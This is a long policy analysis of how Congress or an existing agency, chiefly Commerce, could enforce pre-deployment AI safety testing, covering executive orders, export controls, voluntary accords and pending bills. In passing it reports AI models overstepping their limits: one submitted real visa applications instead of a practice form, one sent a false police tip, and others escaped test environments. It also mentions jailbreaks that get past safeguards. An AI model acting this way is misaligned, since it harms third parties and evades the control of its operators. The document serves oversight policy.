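# Enforcing mandatory pre-deployment AI safety testing through an existing US federal agency

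## What a testing mandate requires and which agencies could run it

Pre-deployment AI testing means examining a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it or starts using it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) under voluntary agreements with developers. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to submit a model for testing or to wait for the result.

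Members of Congress from both parties want to change that, and the newest bills would all give a role to the Department of Commerce. Targeted News Service reported that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, and it carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) groups these two with a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, because under all three a Commerce office would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. Senators were already considering a role for Commerce before these texts appeared. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate among senators over letting the commerce secretary request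 proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A month later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which Roll Call covered in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors argue for compulsory rules, and Jacobs complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. To replace those rules with a federal mandate, Congress would have to decide whether Commerce or another existing department could enforce it, or whether to create a separate AI regulator.

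### The four jobs of an enforcer

A testing mandate requires someone to set a standard, test models against it, verify what developers say about their models, and act when a model or a company fails. Congress could divide these jobs among several bodies, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would do. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, private firms with a government licence would assess the largest developers, the Secretary of Commerce would issue emergency orders, and the Attorney General could go to court for fines.

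To see how the jobs differ, suppose a developer has just finished training Heron, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at biology, and wants to sell it to drug companies and the public within two months.

An assessor can't pass or fail Heron until someone has defined failure. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with a biological weapon, if that help is not publicly available. The bill then defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves assessors without a fixed pass mark. For Heron, an assessor would have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic,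 and two competent assessors could disagree about the same test results.

A narrower standard might forbid release if Heron, with its safeguards on, helps novices complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks more often than a search engine does. Testers could apply that rule consistently, but they would miss any danger outside those tasks. Under either approach, the agency needs legal power to make its standard binding, because a developer can ignore a guideline. Federal law normally requires the agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them.

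Testing then requires access to Heron itself, time before the release date, and people who can recognise a dangerous answer about biology. The testers also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, because they learn little from a refusal about what a determined user could get out of the model. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to supply models with limited or absent guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A mandate would give the agency a right to that access, which now depends on the companies' agreement.

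A testing mandate also has to set when testing is due. Heron's developer may have used the model to write code inside the company for weeks before anyone outside saw it. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a test required only at deployment would miss this period of internal use, although other parts of the bill cover it. The SAFE draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would have government evaluators test a model before internal deployment as well.

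A test result shows how one copy of Heron behaved on certain days. The developer will say that the version on sale is the one tested, that its filters are running and that nothing has gone wrong since. Verification means checking those statements against logs, internal records and what staff say. It continues after release because the product changes. For example, a new service that lets customers retrain Heron on their own data could count as a "substantial modification" under the FRONTIER Act and require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The agency will learn of the change only if the company reports it or an inspector finds it, so verification depends on the right to demand documents and punish false statements.

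Suppose, finally, that the testers find a simple rewording that gets past Heron's biology filters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the regulator's options at what it calls a release gate. The regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, and could withhold permission to release until the evidence is good enough. If the company releases Heron anyway, the government needs a fine or an order that a court will uphold. A developer that has to keep a product off the market will ask a judge which rule it broke, and an agency that has published only guidelines won't be able to cite one.

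### High-risk by use and high-risk by capability

A mandate must also specify which systems it covers. The usual term is "high-risk," which lawmakers use in two senses that cover different systems.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines high risk by use. It lists purposes, among them hiring, credit scoring, exam grading, policing and the running of critical infrastructure, and treats most AI systems built for those purposes as high-risk, along with AI that forms a safety component of products such as medical devices. The size of the model is irrelevant. A modest program that ranks job applicants is covered, and a far more powerful chatbot is not, unless somebody puts it to one of the listed uses. (The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, under the name of systemic risk.)

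The American frontier bills define high risk by capability, meaning what a model could do in anyone's hands, regardless of the use its maker sells it for. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so the drafters use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield explains that regulating specific capabilities would be more direct, but developers and governments often discover those only after training, or even after release, whereas a company can calculate its compute in advance. The threshold also limits how many companies bear the burden, since few can afford such a training run. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

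Compute works as a stand-in for danger only as long as the two rise together, and Belfield acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for the whole approach. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If a better training method let a rival build Heron's equal with a tenth of the compute, the rival's model could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it. The bill also requires a private verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller firm with a dangerous model would face lighter duties.

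Disputes over scope like these have kept bills from passing before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU AI Act and industry practice, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions can become serious obstacles to legislation. It also finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing company practice became law.

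How the mandate defines high-risk affects which agency should run the tests. If a hospital uses Heron to decide which emergency patients to see first, Heron is high-risk by use, and experts in emergency medicine are best placed to judge it. They would have no particular reason to check the same model for weapons knowledge. That work requires biologists with security clearances, who know little about triage. Most of the pressure for pre-release testing concerns capability, which favours agencies with national-security expertise, but a mandate covering both use and capability would need both kinds of examiner.

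### The candidate agencies

Three of the candidates are in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, accredits testing laboratories and writes technical standards, including a framework for managing AI risk, but it has no general power to make companies follow what it publishes. CAISI, which is part of NIST, already tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. FedScoop reports that Congress has never formally authorized it, so the executive branch can decide its name, its mission and probably whether it survives.

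The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the enforcement experience that NIST lacks. It licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge, employs its own investigators and can seek heavy penalties. But its authority covers what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so it doesn't extend to a purely domestic release. Commerce has already stretched that authority by placing export controls on Anthropic's model Fable. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the powers behind that decision ad hoc and potentially legally questionable, and noted that they were not designed with frontier AI in mind.

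The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have classified knowledge of weapons and some of the world's largest supercomputers. It can regulate private companies on matters such as nuclear secrets and appliance efficiency, but not software releases. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed filling that gap with a compulsory testing programme in the department for developers above a compute threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

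The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other vital systems defend themselves, mostly through advice and voluntary cooperation. A bipartisan House bill would go further and let the department order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, is highly skilled at breaking into and protecting computer systems, so it would be well suited to judging a model's hacking ability. However, it is an intelligence agency with no general authority to license commercial products, and its habitual secrecy fits poorly with public rulemaking.

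The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. It could sue a developer that lied about its safety tests, but it ordinarily acts after the misconduct and does not approve products before sale, as sector regulators do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a risky medical device off the market until the maker has shown that it is reasonably safe and effective, and it inspects factories afterwards. Of the candidates, the FDA has the fullest experience of all four jobs, but its field covers almost nothing about Heron beyond its use in a hospital.

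No candidate agency combines broad legal power over AI developers with the expertise to test for every danger that worries Congress. Agencies can share expertise, however. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a task force overseen by CAISI, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), that draws on Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. A lead agency could borrow a weapons scientist from Los Alamos for a month, but not the FDA's power to keep a product off the market, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Legal authority is therefore the better starting point for comparing the candidates.

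### Old powers, a new office or a separate agency

The government could organise a testing regime in three ways. The first is to leave the work with an existing office and its current powers. CAISI's voluntary agreements are one example, and Executive Order 14409, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, is another. This arrangement doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it is limited to what existing statutes allow.

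Alternatively, Congress could pass a statute creating a new office inside an existing department. The December bills take this approach, as did an earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), which would have placed the office in the Department of Commerce. The most ambitious option is a stand-alone agency that regulates only AI, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

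People disagree about whether a new office in an existing department counts as a "new regulator". Hashim and colleagues call such an office "a new regulator in the Commerce Department". IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association, says that a June 2026 draft that would have given CAISI a formal role would create no new agency "per se". Less than three months before that draft, the White House told Congress not to create any new federal "rulemaking body" for AI. That wording seems to cover the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, who would write binding regulations within the Commerce Department, even though no new agency would exist.

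From here on, "dedicated regulator" means only a stand-alone agency, and an office inside Commerce counts as a new office in an existing department, however strong its powers. People commonly use "regulator" more broadly, to include the FDA, which belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which belongs to the Department of Transportation. But the broader use hides the choice that Congress faces. Congress could give a stand-alone agency or a Commerce office the same authority to write rules, demand documents and block a release, but the two would differ in who controls them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the official in charge of AI safety would answer to a cabinet member whose department also exists to promote American business.

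## What agencies can compel under existing law

If Congress passes none of these bills and Heron's developer declines to let anyone outside the company examine the model before launch, the government will have to rely on persuasion or on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Two administrations have tried both since 2023.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI gained access to frontier models by persuading developers to grant it. Under its earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not cover some frontier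 developers.

CAISI can ask for a great deal under these agreements, including model versions without guardrails, but no statute lets it punish a company that sends a model late or stops sending models. Developers do have reasons to cooperate. Government evaluators have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that company staff lack, and a developer would rather learn of a dangerous flaw before release than after. Those reasons weaken when a result threatens a launch date. If CAISI's biologists found a problem with Heron a week before launch, the developer could still release it on schedule.

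### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up a more formal version of voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on June 2, 2026. Under Section 3, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

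The developer may decline any of this. Trump also included a disclaimer, section 3(c), that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would not cover Heron, whose danger lies in biology, unless it was also unusually good at hacking. The order gives Commerce a smaller role than the pending bills would. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on the framework and consult Commerce, through NIST, along with several White House officials.

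The 30-day review window is a compromise, since an earlier draft allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quotes an adviser as saying that Trump delayed signing that version after industry objected. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the window was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations.

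Outsiders can't judge how well the final terms address those problems because the administration kept the terms private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in early August and left with a voluntary framework. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without a published text, small developers that weren't at the meeting have little information to base their plans on.

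The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that a statute already gives to a department. Section 5 also denies developers any right to enforce the order in court, so a company couldn't sue under the order if officials kept a model for 60 days.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce used one of its preserved powers ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had made Fable 5 generally available that week. According to an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), Fable is a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which Anthropic had tightly restricted access to because of cybersecurity fears.

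On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "is informed" letter. With such a letter BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a rule for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two sources of authority:

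- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports and is aimed at military-intelligence users abroad.

Lutnick's stated reason, that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, matches the second provision. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays this reason from Reuters, which obtained the letter.

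Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The letter therefore covered foreign nationals inside the country, and Fortune (2026) reported that these included Anthropic's own employees.

The letter did not bar American citizens from using either model, but they lost access anyway. Five Democratic senators explained in an August letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable and Mythos for everyone worldwide within hours. The company had good reason not to guess, since a willful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

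Private negotiations followed for eighteen days. On June 26 Commerce let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

The technical case for the order remains in dispute. The senators wrote that the national security concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written by an export attorney, sets out both sides. For the government, if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking help, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the details later. Anthropic apparently answered that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model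 to find flaws in code, which other companies' models on the market could also do. Deciding between these accounts would require comparing Fable with its competitors on the same tasks, which export law did not oblige Commerce to do.

### Why an export licence is not a safety test

BIS can delay a release with a letter, and in June it did so within hours. But export law regulates who receives a technology, while a safety test examines what the technology can do. If Heron's developer could prove that every customer was an American citizen, a letter like Lutnick's would let it sell the model to them all, however much Heron helped someone plan an epidemic. A model with excellent safeguards might still need a licence because a foreign army would find it useful.

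Commerce also acted too late for pre-deployment testing, after Fable had gone on sale. Export law does not generally require developers to submit a model before a domestic launch, so BIS has to learn of a danger from the company, another agency or the news. When BIS acts by letter, the letter binds only the company that receives it. A rival whose model could do the same things could keep selling it, which is why the senators asked how the administration would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities.

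It is also unclear whether the regulations reach a model that customers use over the internet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that deemed-export rules apply only when technology is released to a foreign person, and a customer who types questions into Fable receives answers, not the model. The answers are plainly released to the user, but Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information in the answers. If Commerce was worried about answers that Fable might give in future, the essay notes that BIS has previously taken the view that potential access is not a release. In principle, Commerce could have avoided the problem by classifying the models on its list of controlled items, but the result would still have been an export rule.

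Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The charge of de facto licensing

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners, and said it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

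*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. He bases his case on the combination of an order inviting developers to submit models, export controls on Anthropic ten days later, a competitor's decision to then hold back its own model until officials approved, and a framework that the public cannot read. On this account, a company that knows what happened to Anthropic will treat any request as a condition of release.

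The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence that officials influenced a launch date, but weaker evidence of coercion. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even without the example of Anthropic, and Conner allows that it may have done so voluntarily. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is who holds the power, because without published criteria an administration could approve a favoured company's model and hold up a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

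Informal pressure can enforce a testing mandate only while companies believe that Commerce would use its export powers again and win in court. A developer with good lawyers and a model worth billions might take the risk of refusing to comply.

In June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick about these decisions, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Representative Liccardo's office. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The four members asked Lutnick to explain, by June 26, Commerce's legal authority, technical evaluations, standard of evidence and criteria for restoring access.

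The senators' letter of August 3 had nine questions for six officials. Several concern matters that a licensing statute would normally settle:

- Which agencies and officials evaluate the risk of a model and decide whether to restrict it?
- What notice does a company receive, and how can it submit technical evidence or appeal?
- How will officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk?
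- Under what authority do officials ask a developer to modify a model while holding out the prospect of export controls, and how do they record such requests?

The senators also worried that customers might choose a Chinese model if they couldn't predict whether an American one would stay available. They noted in their letter that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June suspension.

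Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House budget hearing in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right about the law, Commerce can take a leading AI model off the market without asking the NSA or the Energy Department whether the danger is real. Some weeks later, the senators were still asking for the standards and the legal basis.

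### Powers to demand information

An agency that can't block a model might still be able to get information from its developer. President Biden tried this in October 2023 with an executive order invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the administration was starting to implement the order's requirement that developers share vital information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department.

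The reporting requirement obliged developers to disclose their test results, but it gave officials no power to delay Heron even if the results were bad. Boak noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests, so a developer could comply by reporting results from tests it had designed itself. NIST was supposed to develop a uniform framework.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. A later president could issue a similar one as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Act in force, so compulsory reporting may not need a new statute. Such an order would best suit dangers that a president can plausibly connect to national defence, such as engineered viruses or attacks on the power grid. A president would struggle to draw that connection for a model that makes poor decisions in a hospital's emergency department.

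The FTC's power over deceptive claims is more durable. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If Heron's developer falsely advertised that independent biologists had tested the model, the FTC could demand internal documents and sworn answers, then bring a case.

A developer can ordinarily avoid an FTC deception charge by making no safety claims or by admitting that its tests were thin. A first violation usually ends in an order to stop, and large fines follow only if the company breaks the order. Section 5 of the FTC Act also bans unfair practices, and the FTC has used that ban against companies that protected customer data carelessly. It could argue that releasing a dangerous model untested is just as careless, but it would have to show that the practice caused or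 was likely to cause substantial injury, which is hard to do before anyone has used the model.

The FTC's deception power could be useful to a government that relies on voluntary promises. If a company tells the public that it will hire an auditor and doesn't, the FTC could treat the broken promise as a misleading claim. It is unclear whether the current administration wants the FTC to do this. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

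### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He also ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should establish. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended during training and deployment. A separate internal team checks that those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

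The accord's measures are a fair outline of what a verification law might require, and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. For now there is no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, has not signed it.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends in February 2027.

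By then the Force had made its first demand, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but had found the real one. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) relayed an Axios report that the Force now required all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents as a national security obligation. The Force's statement, given exclusively to Axios, specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

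The October demand called reports mandatory, but an agency needs a statute before it can punish a company for not reporting, and Aydogan's account mentions none. The Force did not give Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of designing a reporting system until its meeting the following week. That meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. The demand is therefore best understood as a warning. Companies may well heed it, given what Commerce did in June, but an agency could not enforce it in court as a regulation.

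On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published more detailed guidance, which is explicitly voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance centers on the "control incident," in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Events in which an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving belong in a different category. The guidance also covers near-misses, and it advises companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause of each failure. An inspector checking a developer's claims about Heron would want those records, but the developer may choose not to keep them.

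In another case, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Requiring disclosure within 72 hours of discovery would not have prevented most of that delay, so a binding rule would also need to require companies to monitor their models closely enough to notice such incidents.

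Companies also have a reason not to report incidents, since a candid report gives plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence of what engineers knew and when. In November the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even when the report is voluntary, so a developer can decline to tell NIST about an incident but risks prosecution if it lies about one.

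The accord originally had no deadlines, but officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

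These pledges remain voluntary, and missing a deadline carries no penalty. The parties also didn't set a date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 will have met that deadline even if the auditor hasn't yet examined any models.

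## How the proposed bills assign testing and approval

Since 2023, members of Congress have been drafting bills that would turn pledges like these into legal duties, but none has become law. The bills differ on which office would be in charge, which systems they cover, who tests those systems, whether a developer needs approval before release, and when the duties start.

The table compares seven proposals on those points. The entries for the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act come from the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and the entry for Anthropic's draft comes from press accounts of a leaked copy.

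| Proposal | Office in charge | Systems covered | Who tests | Approval before release? | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.3312 (2023) | Commerce | "Critical-impact" AI, defined by use | The company deploying the system | No, the company certifies itself | 30 days before public release |
| S.2938 (2025) | Energy | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The department, with outside evaluators | The developer must join the testing programme first | Before release, once the programme exists |
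| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | CAISI, in Commerce | Frontier models, with the main duties on developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Private auditors and verifiers; federal testing is voluntary | No | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | New Under Secretary in Commerce | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; verifiers only for the largest developers | Licensed private verifiers | No, but Commerce can issue emergency orders | For verifiers, up to a year after Commerce licenses the first one |
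| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Commerce | Frontier models | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | No, but the government can block a model that poses an imminent risk | At periodic evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | New office in Commerce | Advanced AI models | Private verifiers | Yes | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Secretary can block release | Before internal use; most duties begin 18 months after enactment |

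Six of the seven proposals designate the Department of Commerce. They differ much more on what powers it should have, and drafters' aims have changed considerably since the early bills.

### The bills of 2023 to 2025

Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S.3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, in November 2023. The bill defined risk by use, and its "critical-impact" category covered AI systems that make significant decisions in criminal justice, critical infrastructure operations, or the identification of people from biometric data without their consent. A company deploying such a system would have had to assess its risks at least 30 days before making it public, and to certify that the system met testing standards set by the Commerce Department.

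These duties would not have applied to Heron, the biology model from the earlier example. Using Heron for triage in a hospital would have counted as "high-impact" AI, a lighter category that required only a transparency report. Heron would have belonged to neither category if it were sold as a general-purpose assistant, regardless of its virology capabilities. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

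By then, other senators were more worried about AI capabilities. In 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, describes the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with such extreme risks. That December, Romney turned it into S.5616, a Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

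Senators Hawley and Blumenthal next proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S.2938), which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the programme would examine training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output). Testers would attack each model to find its weaknesses, and outside evaluators could take part.

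The bill bars a developer from deploying a system unless the developer takes part in the programme and hands over the material that the department requests. This is a weaker condition than the one Nextgov describes, under which a system stays off the market until it meets safety criteria. A developer that had cooperated fully would have complied even if the department's biologists found that Heron could help someone make a weapon. Congress would decide later what to do with the evidence the programme produced.

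As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on what the programme has learned. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. Congress would therefore get test results before it wrote standards, but for at least a year developers could lawfully release models that tested badly.

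### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. CAISI has never had a statutory basis, and the draft's first title would provide one by formally establishing the centre within Commerce, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. The draft would not have given CAISI a right to test, since its federal model-testing programme was voluntary, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

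The draft put the compulsory work on companies and private reviewers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year would have to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. CAISI would administer the scheme. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the companies' non-public reports and could share enforcement with the US Attorney General. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". That is an advantage for a scheme run by a cabinet department, because a state could sue even if the administration preferred not to.

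In exchange, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This override, called preemption, attracted most of the criticism. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. He said in an article carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

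Industry and labour groups opposed the draft too. It also covered the workforce, education and research, which gave more groups a reason to object. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) nevertheless described the draft as the best chance so far of significant federal action.

### The July FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded by cutting the draft down to the part on overseeing frontier models, which they introduced on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* names the bill's four cosponsors as Peters, Franklin, Subramanyam and Houchin. The bill gave the leading role to the Under Secretary instead of CAISI.

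The bill places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report on it by the day it is released, including the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Only a "very large" developer, above the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, needs a licensed verifier.

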